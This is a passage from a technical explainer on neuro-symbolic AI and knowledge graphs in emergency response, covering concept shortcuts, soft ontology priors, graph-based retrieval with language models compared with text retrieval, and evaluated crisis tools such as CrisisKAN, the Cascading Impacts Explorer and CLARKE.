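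If there are no concept labels, the builder can train several copies of the system from different starting weights and compare their concepts. If one copy identifies a pedestrian where another identifies a red light, the task allows a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because all the copies may have learned the same one.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies require either labels or expert time, which hybrid systems were supposed to save. The table draws on the same survey.

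| Remedy | Cost | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts as well as the answers | People mark lights and pedestrians in the pictures | In the worst case, every combination of concepts needs labels |
| Tie each concept to a few labelled examples | A handful of labels per concept | Works only if examples of a concept look alike to the network |
| Add a rule | An expert finds a true rule that tells the concepts apart | Some tasks have none, as with addition |
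| Train on a second task with the same concepts | Labels for the second task | Some pairs of tasks leave shortcuts open |
| Make the network redraw the input from its concepts | A larger network and longer training | Catches merged concepts but not swapped ones, and is impractical for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | The position of each object | Useless if the input has no separate objects |

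An added rule can take very little work to write. For the car, it could be that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights then breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian appears in front of a green light, if the training pictures include such scenes. A second task has to be chosen with more care. For the digits 4, 5, 3 and 2, training on the sum of each pair and which digit is larger still leaves a wrong reading that fits. Training on the sum and the product still lets the network swap the two digits of a pair, but also training on which digit is larger leaves only the right reading.

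Researchers have tried four remedies for shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures: concept labels, a few labelled examples per concept, pseudo-labels that a program derives from the rules, and a penalty that spreads the network's guesses across all concepts. None prevented every shortcut, although the first two did on simpler artificial pictures. A foundation model could label concepts at low cost, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

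If shortcuts remain, the system can at least be less confident about the affected concepts. A method called BEARS trains several networks, pushes them towards different readings of the concepts, and averages their outputs. Where the task allows only one reading, the networks agree and the average is confident. Where it allows several, they disagree, and the dispatcher would see something like "flood 0.5, fallen tree 0.5" next to a firm "road closed". BEARS needs several times as much training and doesn't remove the shortcut, but it shows people which lines of the trace not to trust.

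### Soft ontology priors

An ontology could supply the extra rules without further labels, as long as one wrong rule doesn't ruin the training. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) tried to prevent this by having each rule make a forbidden combination less probable instead of impossible.

Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.6 and a green light 0.5. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A hard rule against red and green together would set this to zero. A soft rule of weight 1 multiplies it by e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, which leaves 0.11. The program then divides all the probabilities by their total, 0.81, so that they add up to 1 again. Training still uses only the labels for the final answer, but it now favours readings of the concepts that fit the ontology.

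The researchers tested this on a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The table gives the share of correct answers and the F1 score for the concepts.

| Method | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts | Digit sums: answers | Digit sums: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, adapted | 76.6% | 0.31 | 52.6% | 0.22 |
| The same ontology as hard rules | 76.6% | 0.33 | 98.7% | 0.27 |
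| Soft ontology priors | 76.8% | 0.36 | 98.8% | 0.50 |
| Labels for all concepts | 77.0% | 0.46 | 98.9% | 0.99 |

The digit sums show that a right answer reveals little about the concepts. With hard rules, the system got nearly 99% of the sums right but had a concept score of only 0.27, mainly because a network that sees both pictures can swap the left and right digits. The soft rules nearly doubled that score, but only because one of them concerned the order of the two digits, a regularity the researchers had built into the data. Without that rule the score fell to 0.26, close to the 0.22 of a system with no soft rules. An ontology therefore helps if it happens to contain the fact that the labels don't determine, and adding other true facts does little.

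The soft rules can also use the predicted sum to correct the concepts after the network has read the pictures. The corrected digits had a concept score of 0.92, and nine of ten training runs came close to the result with full labels. A trace built on them would therefore usually contain the right digits, even where the network had misread the pictures.

On the driving pictures, the gain over hard rules was about 0.03, and labels for the concepts added a further gain three times as large. The system also stayed overconfident. Its confidence in a concept differed from its accuracy by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.18 for an ensemble of three networks trained with BEARS. However, the ensemble was worse at identifying the concepts, with a score of 0.29.

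The method tolerates missing rules better than wrong ones. When Song and Hoehndorf deleted rules at random, the quality of the corrected concepts declined gradually. When they inserted a rule that favoured a shortcut, the system moved towards the shortcut, and it moved further as they raised the rule's weight. A hard rule can give the true combination a probability of zero. A soft rule avoids this but can still teach the system the wrong concept, and the trace would then show the ontology as support for that concept.

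### Comparing printed rules with predictions

Rules learned from the graph need their own test. A rule miner such as AnyBURL proposes new links by applying its rules, so the rule it displays is the one that produced the link. Some other rule learners are trained like neural networks. They weight many possible rules at once and add up the weights of those that apply, and a separate step then prints the rules with large weights. The predictions of the printed rules may differ from the model's.

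Suppose the model proposes a link when the weights of the rules supporting it total more than 0.5, and the program prints only rules with a weight of at least 0.3. If six rules of weight 0.1 support the claim that St Anne serves a certain village, their total is 0.6, so the model proposes the link, but the program prints none of the rules that explain why. A printed rule can also be misleading, because a rule of weight 0.4 seems to imply a link wherever its conditions hold, but the model doesn't propose the link if no other rule supports it.

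A builder can test whether the printed rules reflect the model's computation by running the rules alone over the graph and comparing the resulting links with the model's. Suppose the model proposes 100 links, the rules produce 80, and 70 are in both sets. Then 30 of the model's links have no printed rule behind them, and the model rejects 10 links that the rules imply. If the two sets differ much, it is better to discard the model and use the printed rules as the system. Accuracy may fall, but a person can then read the reason for every link.

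### What published evaluations measure

Few published systems have gone through tests like these. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, covers 63 studies of systems that reason over a graph or an ontology, narrowed from 917 papers in a search of three databases up to February 2026. It records which datasets and measures each study used.

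The most common measure, used in 40 of the 63 studies, was Hits@K. The tester hides a known link, such as the fact that Mill Bridge carries Route 9, and counts a success if Route 9 is among the system's K best guesses for the road. Mean reciprocal rank was used in 31 studies, many of which also used Hits@K. It scores each right answer as 1 divided by its rank, so tenth place scores 1/10, and averages the scores. Both measure whether the right answer ranks high, so a system could score perfectly on both even if every path it displays is unrelated to its computation.

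Measures of explanations and logic were rare. Most, such as an "explainability index" or the share of outputs that satisfy the constraints, appeared in only one or a few papers. For rule learning, the review lists measures of how good the rules are and how well the system ranks links, but none that compares the printed rules with the model's predictions.

The datasets add to the problem. Only 26 of the 83 used in the studies served more than one system, so most results can't be compared with another system's. The most popular datasets come from WordNet and from Freebase, a general graph of people, places and works. They contain few explicit rules, and a system can do well on them by learning which links tend to occur together. Loesch and colleagues also criticise tests in which a system uses a graph to answer questions in ordinary language, because the final score doesn't show whether a wrong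 answer came from misreading the question, linking a name to the wrong node or reasoning badly.

They propose to judge systems on the dataset, the kinds of reasoning it requires, the experimental setup, the measures, and how well the system copes with noise and unfamiliar data. Their measures include logical correctness and the faithfulness of explanations. Their noise tests include false triples, similar to those Raman and colleagues used.

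The review may have missed some studies that tested their explanations, because one person screened the titles and abstracts, the team looked only at the first 100 or 200 results of each search, and they left out papers without peer review. But a few missed papers would not close the gap between the 40 studies with Hits@K and the handful with any measure of explanation.

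## Using the graph with a large language model

A large language model is already trained and can often recognise a flood report without labelled examples, which changes the claims about both data and explanation. The graph can still reduce task-specific training, because the county can put the fact about Route 9 into the prompt (the text the model receives with each question) instead of training the model on examples about Route 9. Because no rule produces the answer, the explanation the dispatcher sees consists of the facts that a program retrieved and gave to the model.

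Ordinary documents offer the same two benefits. A program can search the county's flood plans for passages about Mill Bridge, and the model can quote them. So to find out what the graph adds, a builder has to compare it with text retrieval as well as with the model alone.

A graph can also supply training material. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* describes how a program turned a textbook graph into 13,919 questions about single triples and 30,000 about chains of two, each with a worked answer. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on these questions without labelling any by hand. In the last stage, the model earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and up to 0.8 more if its reasoning mentioned the concepts on the graph's path. The trained model beat a far larger general model on chains of three to five links, but those test questions came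 from the same graph, so the result doesn't show how the model performs on neuroscience outside the graph.

### Graph retrieval step by step

Suppose a dispatcher types, "Which hospital could a flood at Mill Bridge cut off?" A basic graph retrieval system handles the question in five steps:

1. A program links the words "Mill Bridge" to the node for the bridge.
2. It fetches the triples within two links of that node, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and keeps the best 50. These include (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 9) and (Route 9, only access to, St Anne Hospital), along with facts about the bridge's age and the villages on the road.
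3. It writes the triples into the prompt as short sentences, then adds the question and an instruction to answer only from these facts and to quote the ones used.
4. The model answers "St Anne Hospital" and quotes two triples.
5. The program checks that the prompt contained both triples and shows them to the dispatcher, with links to the road register.

The format used in step 3 mostly has no effect on the results. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions about Wikidata. Neither changing the order of the triples nor adding irrelevant ones, up to a total of 200, made a measurable difference. The syntax mattered only when it replaced relation names with codes, such as P166 for "award received". F1 was about 0.50 with codes, compared with 0.58 or 0.59 for every format with readable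 names.

Microsoft's GraphRAG, the best-known system of this kind, retrieves summaries as well as facts. It builds a graph from a collection of documents and divides it into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes. A language model then summarizes each community. Local search retrieves the information around the nodes named in the question, plus the summaries of small communities. Global search retrieves only the summaries of large ones. Local search would probably find St Anne, but global search might return "Route 9 serves several villages and a hospital", which omits that the hospital has no other road.

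### Queries, walks and permitted paths

The model can also do part of the search by writing a database query, as in LinkQ. The database then returns exactly what the graph implies, however large the graph is. But the query fails if the model writes "sole access" where the graph has "only access to".

*BYOKG-RAG* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes only a chain of relations, here "carries" and then "only access to". A program follows the chain from the linked node and keeps the paths that exist. Reasoning on Graphs, an earlier system, also has the model plan chains of relations first and then answer from the matching paths. BYOKG-RAG also retrieves the shortest paths between the things in the question and the model's guesses at the answer. This is riskier because the shortest path is often not the one that justifies the answer, as *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training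 and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) points out. If the graph contains (Mill Bridge, near, St Anne Hospital), that link is the shortest path between the two, but it gives no reason to think a flood would cut the hospital off.

In Think-on-Graph, the model follows relations from node to node. For Mill Bridge, a program would list the node's relations, such as "carries", "built in" and "maintained by". The model picks "carries" and reaches Route 9, then picks "only access to" from a new list and reaches St Anne. After each step it checks whether the facts so far are enough to answer, and it follows several paths at once in case its first choice was wrong. Each step requires at least one call to the model, and a weak model picks the wrong relation more often. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) found that systems in which the model chooses the path through the graph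 did much worse with a weaker model.

While the model writes out a path, Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR) blocks any word that would not continue a path in the graph. The model therefore can't invent a fact such as (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 12), though it can still choose a real path that is irrelevant to the question.

### Faulty answer keys and the gain over the model alone

Most tests of such systems use two sets of questions, WebQSP and CWQ, in which about half of the question-answer pairs are faulty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked by hand more than 1,000 pairs from 16 benchmarks for questions over graphs. They judged 57% correct on average, with 52% for WebQSP (from a sample of 100) and 49% for CWQ (from a sample of 300). The WebQSP figure could easily be off by ten points, but even at 62% correct, more than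 a third of the pairs would be faulty.

Some errors in the answer keys are obvious. The listed answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" was 2005, and the one for a question about Peru's current president was a man who left office in 2016. Other questions had several correct answers but only one in the key, or had no factual answer. Systems can lose marks for correct answers to such questions, so a lead of a few points on WebQSP or CWQ means little.

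The same researchers then built a replacement set of questions. A language model wrote them from pieces of Wikidata, and a program kept only those whose answers it could confirm with a database query. In a hand check of 300 questions, 96% were correct. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,079 of the new questions, counting correct answers as right even if they were worded differently.

| Model | Alone | With graph retrieval | With exactly the right triples |
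|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.3 | 27.3 (Reasoning on Graphs) | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 59.0 (GCR), 59.9 (Think-on-Graph), 60.2 (Plan-on-Graph) | 84.9 |

Graph retrieval added five or six points to GPT-4o. Its successor, GPT-4.1, scored 57.0 with no graph, so changing the model alone gave about half of that gain. The last column shows that both models can use the right triples when given them, and that most of the remaining errors come from the search. The county will probably gain less than the table suggests, because every answer in this benchmark is in Wikidata by design, while the county's graph has gaps.

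The instruction in the prompt can also distort a comparison with the model alone. When given no facts, Canedo's models had an F1 of 0.30 if they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 if the prompt restricted them to "the provided facts". He first applied this restriction only to the prompts with a graph, and the graph appeared to hurt performance on questions that join three or four facts. He retracted that result. When he applied the restriction to both sets of prompts, the graph helped on questions that join up to three facts, but he had too little data on four-fact questions to tell whether it helped there.

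### Against ordinary text retrieval

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) make the most careful comparison with text retrieval in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They gave every system the same documents and used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to write the answers. The text system split the documents into passages and fetched the ten closest in meaning to the question. One of the graph systems, HippoRAG2, uses its graph only to choose which passages of the original text to fetch.

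The table gives a score in per cent for each kind of question. The first column is F1 on Natural Questions, the second is F1 on HotpotQA, and the others are accuracy on MultiHop-RAG.

| System | Single fact | Facts from two pages | Comparison | Order of events | No answer in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
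| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 97.3 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

Text retrieval was best on single facts. The best graph system led by only three points on questions that join facts from two pages, but by about 20 points on questions about the order of events. Triples alone did badly because about a third of the right answers were missing from the graph. The control room's basic system also relies on triples alone, so it could have the same problem.

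The last column, which covers questions the documents cannot answer, matters most in an emergency. The right response is to say that the documents do not contain the answer, but Microsoft's global search gave some other answer four times out of five. When Han and colleagues used a stronger model to build the graph and a larger Llama model to answer, local search's overall score rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, against 65.8% for text retrieval. But its score on the unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Giving the model both the retrieved text and the retrieved graph material produced the best results, beating the top single method by 6.4% on this benchmark.

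Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, found a similar pattern with questions about old novels and medical guidelines. On the novels, HippoRAG2 and text retrieval were about equal on single facts (60.1% and 60.9%), but HippoRAG2 led by ten points on questions that connect several passages (53.4% against 42.9%). On the guidelines, that lead shrank to three points. Text retrieval already found 86% of the evidence for such questions in the guidelines, compared with 64% in the novels, so the graph had less to add. The researchers derived their questions from structured facts extracted from the texts, which may favour graph systems.

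The graph systems had an easier search than the text system in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), so the much larger gain reported there needs a correction. The graph systems held only the documents supplied with each question, while the text system searched a copy of all of Wikipedia. Graphs added 27 points on questions that join several facts and half a point on the rest. On HotpotQA, the gap was 28 points, whereas Han and colleagues, who gave both systems the same documents, measured three. The easier search probably explains most of that difference. Fan and colleagues' trend with model size is more useful. When they moved from a model with 3 billion weights to one with 7 billion, the average gap between graph and text fell from 14.7 points to 9.8.

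### What the gain costs

Some graph systems need very long prompts. For the novels, Xiang and colleagues counted an average of 879 tokens per prompt for text retrieval, 1,008 for HippoRAG2, 38,707 for Microsoft's local search and 100,832 for LightRAG, another graph system.

HippoRAG2 keeps its prompts short but uses many tokens to build the graph. On a benchmark of long documents, Han and colleagues counted 220.6 million tokens in total, against 32.9 million for text retrieval. The difference in cost is even larger, because text retrieval processed nearly all its tokens with a cheap embedding model, while HippoRAG2 processed 184.5 million with a language model. HippoRAG2 scored 5.2 points higher than text retrieval on questions that span several documents and 3.7 points lower on questions about a single document.

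*Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) describes a method that builds its graph without a language model. The method averaged an F1 of 66.5, two points above HippoRAG2, which used 14.5 million tokens to build its graph. The developers tested their own method, but the result suggests that much of the language-model processing used for extraction is avoidable.

In *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare their system, EffiRAG, with others on answer quality and cost. In EffiRAG, triples point to passages and the model answers mainly from the passages. A language model judged the systems' answers to 120 questions that required several documents. EffiRAG beat LightRAG on 93 questions and lost on 7, and it cost $0.41 against LightRAG's $0.95. Against a text system that combined keyword search with search by meaning, EffiRAG won 43, lost 21 and tied 56, but the text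 system cost $0.145.

One variant of EffiRAG used only the graph's records, without the source passages. The judge preferred the version with passages in 195 of 240 comparisons. A short triple can lose a date, a condition or a "not" that was in the original sentence.

A language model made these judgments, and Han and colleagues found that language models used as judges sometimes reverse their preference when the two answers swap places. Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed this order bias by having every pair judged in both orders and counting a win only if the two judgments agreed.

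### When the model can search more than once

Most of these systems search once and then answer. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next search, so it can follow a chain of facts without a graph. It could search the county's documents for Mill Bridge, read that the bridge carries Route 9, and then search for Route 9.

Repeated searching can matter more than the choice of graph. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) tested three graph systems with GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model. The systems answered 42%, 28% and 28% of questions correctly in their own pipelines, and 89%, 83% and 85% when an agent using the same model could search them repeatedly.

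An agent may not need the graph. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), an agent that could only search documents ranked a correct result first 68.8% of the time. Adding graph tools lowered that to 60.6% and raised token use from 237,000 to 466,000. Single-pass graph retrieval reached 64.2% with 49,000 tokens.

Small models benefit less reliably from repeated searching. Fan and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights and found that one agent design raised text retrieval's score from 19.0% to 38.2% on HotpotQA but lowered it from 21.0% to 13.3% on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that require combining several facts.

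If the control room's facts are now in flood plans and incident reports, a graph needs to outperform an agent with an ordinary text search. If they are in the road register, the county can import them and avoid most of the construction costs described above.

### Whether the answer depends on the cited facts

A language model can cite a triple that wasn't in its prompt. In Canedo's tests, 85% of the cited triples matched one in the prompt, and 90% did when the prompt used plain sentences. A program can catch the unmatched ones before the dispatcher sees them by checking each cited triple against those in the prompt.

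Canedo calls this measure faithfulness, but a matching citation shows only that the cited triple was in the prompt, not that the model used it. When he required the models to cite their evidence before answering, the share of matching citations rose by about three points, while F1 for the answers fell by two.

He also tested whether the answers depended on the chain of triples that leads to the answer. Each prompt held 50 triples, including that chain. When he kept the chain and replaced the other triples with unrelated facts, F1 stayed at 0.58. When he replaced the whole set with the triples for a different question, F1 fell to 0.005 under the instruction to use only the provided facts. The models were therefore using the chain.

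The result was different when the models could add their own knowledge. The wrong triples lowered F1 from 0.63 to 0.23, and nearly all of what remained came from questions that the models could answer without a graph, where F1 was 0.55. On the other questions it was 0.006. A path displayed beside a well-known fact may therefore have nothing to do with the answer. The risk is lower for local facts that the model has not memorised, such as the one about Route 9.

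The absolute scores may be unreliable because 82 of the 125 questions came from LC-QuAD, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues judged only 38% of a small sample from that dataset correct. Wrong answer keys affect every condition, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves.

A model that depends on the graph is also affected by the graph's mistakes. Canedo's models gave no sign that the substituted triples were wrong. He cites an earlier experiment in which false triples planted in the graph lowered the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%.

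*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests sorting a system's answers into three groups: answers a program derived entirely from the graph, answers the model chose from candidates in the graph, and answers from the model's memory. The control room could label each answer this way on the dispatcher's screen. A perturbation test works here too. If the county changes the hospital in a copy of the graph and the model still answers "St Anne", the answer doesn't come from the triple the model cites.

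## Putting a hybrid to work in crisis response

Advocates recommend hybrids for emergencies because the two claimed benefits, needing less data and giving better explanations, would matter more there than in most other work. Place names, damage and the words people use differ from one disaster to the next, so examples from earlier floods fit only partly. Labels for the new flood arrive late. A clerk needs more than four hours to label 500 messages, and the river may have peaked by then. Labels for damage can take weeks because somebody has to inspect the buildings. Somebody must also answer for each decision. If a dispatcher sends the only high-water vehicle to St Anne while a village waits, investigators may ask months later what the system displayed and why.

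A control room might use AI to sort messages and images, build a picture of events, trace knock-on failures and set priorities. The knowledge graph helps least with sorting, the task researchers have measured most thoroughly.

### Sorting messages and images

Gupta, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *CrisisKAN*, built a system that sorts tweets with photographs and draws on outside knowledge to do it. Earlier researchers had lengthened tweets with facts about their topic or author, or with Wikipedia text, because a short post contains so little. CrisisKAN handles each tweet in four steps:

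1. A program finds names in the tweet that have Wikipedia articles, such as "Hurricane Harvey", "Texas" and "Bayside", and keeps those that score above a relevance threshold.
2. It adds text from those articles to the end of the tweet.
3. ELECTRA, a language model, turns the longer text into numbers, and an image network does the same for the photograph.
4. A further module uses the text to weight the image features and the image to weight the text features, so that a misleading photograph counts for less. A final network then chooses the category.

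The tweets come from CrisisMMD, a collection about seven disasters in 2017. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three tasks. The last column gives F1 averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Task | Training pairs | ELECTRA, text only | Best earlier system for text and images | CrisisKAN | CrisisKAN, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative or not | 9,601 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
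| Kind of impact, five categories | 2,874 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 70.3 |
| Severity of damage, three levels | 2,461 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 63.1 |

Removing the Wikipedia text lowered scores on the first two tasks by about two percentage points. On the five impact categories, that is nine of the 451 test pairs. Replacing ELECTRA with either of two other language models lowered the score on the same task by 2.9 to 4.5 points, so the choice of language model mattered more than the added knowledge. Gupta and colleagues report one score per system without the spread between training runs, and they didn't try adding text from unrelated articles, the equivalent of a scrambled graph.

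The gap between 93.6% accuracy and an average F1 of 70.3 means that the system does much worse on some of the rarer categories. One of the five categories covers people who are injured, dead, missing or found, and a control room would need to see the score for that category before relying on the system. The tests also leave out tweets whose text and photograph have different labels. When the training set included such tweets, accuracy on the same tests fell to 86.9% and 90.1%, and CrisisKAN's lead over the strongest rival in that comparison shrank to about one point.

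The two points may also be unavailable during a disaster. The Wikipedia article on a hurricane grows during and after the storm, which Gupta and colleagues name as a limitation of their system. A classifier that reads today's article about Hurricane Harvey gets a description of the damage that nobody had when the tweets appeared. The county's own facts don't have this problem, because its roads and hospitals were there before the storm. For a system that must work on the first night, it is therefore better to add facts about the place than facts about the event.

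To explain a classification, CrisisKAN draws a heat map over the photograph. It calculates how strongly each image feature raises the score of the chosen category, adds up the features weighted by those strengths, and colours the areas where the total is positive. The map can show a dispatcher that the system responded to the water and not to the sky. It doesn't show how the tweet or the Wikipedia text affected the classification. Gupta and colleagues judged the maps by eye on a few examples.

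CrisisKAN contains no triples, so its results are evidence about adding text, not about knowledge graphs. The models it was compared with also predate the current generation of pre-trained models. A county that only needs sorting should try one of those current models first.

### Building a picture of events

If forty messages report water at Mill Bridge, a dispatcher needs to see a single flood on the screen. A graph can do this by giving the flood its own node. Each message also gets a node, which records its time and sender and links to the flood. If a message calls the bridge "the old mill crossing", entity linking has to match that name to Mill Bridge, or the screen will show two floods.

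The links to senders help with judging certainty. Suppose the network gives each of two messages a 0.8 probability of truly reporting a flood. If its errors on the two are independent, the chance that at least one report is true is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96. If the second message merely repeats the first, the chance is still 0.8. A graph that records who copied whom can distinguish these cases, unlike a simple count of messages.

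Many organisations hold the shared facts behind the events. *Towards Crisis Response and Intervention Using Knowledge Graphs* (Anjomshoaa, Schuster and colleagues, 2023) describes CRISP, a graph that merges data from several organisations involved in disaster management in Austria into one view of infrastructure, networks and services. The paper also presents preliminary analyses of those networks. Its summary describes neither a neural network nor use by responders, so CRISP is best understood as the graph half of a possible hybrid.

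Merged records have gaps, and a learned model can estimate what is missing. In *Knowledge graphs to support real‐time flood impact evaluation*, Johnson, Narock and colleagues (2022) combined three large open collections of building data using a method that can scale to the continental United States. They turned the result into a knowledge graph and built machine-learning models on it to estimate unknown values for disaster response. One such value might be the height of a building's ground floor, which determines whether a metre of water enters it. This is a full hybrid, but responders must be able to tell estimates from measurements. A triple with an estimated height should therefore carry a label saying so and a probability, and any warning that depends on it should show both.

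### Tracing knock-on failures

The strongest reason to use a graph in an emergency is that it can hold the dependencies between sites, which people already have on record but no photograph shows. The most developed example is the Cascading Impacts Explorer, which the US National Weather Service built with the mapping software company Esri and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Esri's *Beyond the Flood Forecast* (2026) describes a forecast layer that shows where rivers will flood over the next ten days and a knowledge graph that holds the dependencies. A forecaster can follow a chain from a flooded road to a damaged water treatment plant, then to a hospital that loses its water. The graph comes from Project Homeland, which MITRE built for energy and defence planning. According to another Esri article, that project could trace how a flood at one neighbourhood's electrical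 substation in Fort Lauderdale might affect water treatment, hospitals and emergency services across the region.

The developers tried the tool on Hurricane Helene, with the date set to 26 September 2024, the day before the storm made landfall. One hospital near Asheville, North Carolina, lies outside the flood zone but gets its water from the North Fork treatment plant. When the developers asked how many schools depend on the same plant, the tool returned 66, with more than 25,000 students, over 18,000 of them eligible for free lunches. The plant failed in the real storm, and the schools closed for a month.

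This shows that the graph holds useful facts, but it's a weak test of prediction because the person who typed the question already knew which plant had failed. The plant was exposed to debris carried by the flood rather than to the floodwater itself, so a forecast of water levels might not have singled it out. The graph lists what depends on the plant but not how likely the plant is to fail. Esri says the developers also tuned the model of consequences on data from Helene, so a fair test would need a different storm.

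The neural network in this hybrid is a large language model that turns typed questions into queries on the graph. MITRE's chief engineer for the project wants the developers to improve and validate these queries further. Until then, a user can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong count by also asking for the list of schools, where a missing one is easier to spot. The article comes from the company whose software the tool runs on, and it describes a prototype about a year after the first conversation. Forecasters and emergency managers work with the developers every week, but the article reports no use during a live storm.

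A network trained on labelled examples could hardly match the hybrid on this task, because before Helene few if any examples could have linked that plant's failure to those 66 schools. The hybrid needs fewer labels because it reads the links from records, and an ordinary database query would need just as few.

### Setting priorities

When the system has several warnings, a program can rank them by multiplying the probability of each event by the number of people it would affect. Suppose St Anne has 150 patients and a 0.72 chance of losing its road, while a village of 400 people has a 0.3 chance. The expected numbers of people affected are 108 and 120, so the program ranks the village first. If the county counts each patient as two people because patients can't walk out, St Anne scores 216 and moves to the top.

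No number of labelled examples can settle whether the right factor is one, two or five. A neural network trained on past dispatches would learn whatever factor earlier dispatchers had applied, and nobody could read it from the weights. With an explicit rule, the county's elected officials can see the factor, debate it and approve it, though they still shouldn't let the program act on it alone.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) gives the same advice about AI in general. SAPEA, a network of European academies that reviews evidence for the European Commission, produced the review at the request of the Commission's emergency response centre. A working group of eight experts wrote it in under six months and concluded that AI does well on standardised tasks with a lot of data, such as early warning, damage assessment from satellite images and processing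 social media. These tasks are typical of frequent disasters like floods, wildfires and droughts. The group found that AI is not yet well suited to highly varied contexts, to situations that are new or lack suitable training data, or to decisions that involve moral choices and trade-offs.

Advocates recommend hybrids for new situations with little training data, but SAPEA's general verdict doesn't support buying one for that reason, so the burden of proof is on the builder. SAPEA also declines to give universal maturity scores, because a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different sensors, terrain or records. Likewise, a well-kept graph in one county is no evidence about the graph in the next.

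The review ends with policy options for discussion, including a European framework for preparing data before a crisis, AI training for crisis staff, and shared benchmarks for testing such tools. The data framework would help hybrids most, because emergency services can agree on identifiers for bridges and hospitals far more easily before a flood than during one.

### Tools in service without a graph

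Responders already use AI tools that aren't described as using a knowledge graph. One is Texas A&M University's CLARKE, which assesses damage from drone pictures. According to Texas A&M (2026), developers trained it on images of more than 21,000 homes from ten major disasters, and it produces a damage map in minutes, a job that used to take 18 to 24 hours. It also marks damaged roads and helps crews plan routes around them. The university has trained 125 responders from 63 agencies, and teams used the tool in Florida and Pennsylvania after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

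CLARKE makes up for the shortage of labels by using labels from many past disasters. This works because torn-off roofs look much the same from one hurricane to the next. It would not work for local facts, such as Route 9 being the only road to St Anne. The university reports speed and training numbers but not accuracy, so readers can't tell how well the approach carries over to a disaster unlike the ten it was trained on.

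Flood forecasting is the most developed application. *NOAA expands flood prediction tool* (E&E News) reports that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) maps of expected flooding cover areas with 204 million people, up from 34 million two years earlier. NASA (2026) describes a machine-learning system that uses data from satellite networks to help meteorologists at NOAA's National Weather Service forecast flash floods more efficiently.

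| System | Task | Does it join a network to a graph? | Have responders used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisKAN | Sorting tweets and photographs | No, it adds Wikipedia text | No use reported |
| CRISP | Shared view of infrastructure | A graph, with no network described | No use reported |
| US building graph | Filling gaps in building records | Yes, learned models run over the graph | No use reported |
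| Cascading Impacts Explorer | Tracing knock-on failures | Yes, a language model queries the graph | Prototype, tried on a past hurricane |
| CLARKE | Mapping damage from drone pictures | No graph described | Yes, after two hurricanes in 2024 |
| NOAA's flood maps | Forecasting where water will go | No graph described | Yes, in regular service |

The hybrids in this table have no reported use in an emergency, and the tools in regular use aren't hybrids. This is probably partly because a damage map is easy to check against the photograph, while a dependency chain relies on records that many organisations have to keep correct. The two kinds of tool could also be used together. When CLARKE marks a stretch of Route 9 as blocked, a program could enter the closure in the county's graph with the time of the drone flight, and the chain to St Anne would follow from that entry.

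### Acceptance checks

Before a control room relies on a hybrid, it should test the system on disasters left entirely out of training, so that the network can't score well just by recognising a bridge's name or a storm's hashtag. With CrisisMMD's seven disasters, this would mean training on six, testing on the seventh, and repeating until each disaster had been the test once. Gupta and colleagues report no such test for CrisisKAN.

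Before testing a hybrid on a held-out disaster, the tester also has to restore the graph to its state on the day before the disaster, because facts added afterwards may contain the answers. Suppose a clerk entered (Ash Lane, floods with, Mill Bridge) after the 2024 flood. With that triple in the graph, a test on the 2024 flood would measure what the clerk had recorded. Rules and linker place names added after the disaster have to be removed too. Running this test on past events takes little extra work, but is only possible if the builders have kept dated copies of the graph, such as one each month.

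With only seven disasters, a hybrid that was no better or worse than the network alone would win on all seven about once in 128 tries and on at least six about once in 16. A lead in six of the seven is therefore weak evidence. The tester should look at the worst disaster as well as the average, because the county will face one flood at a time.

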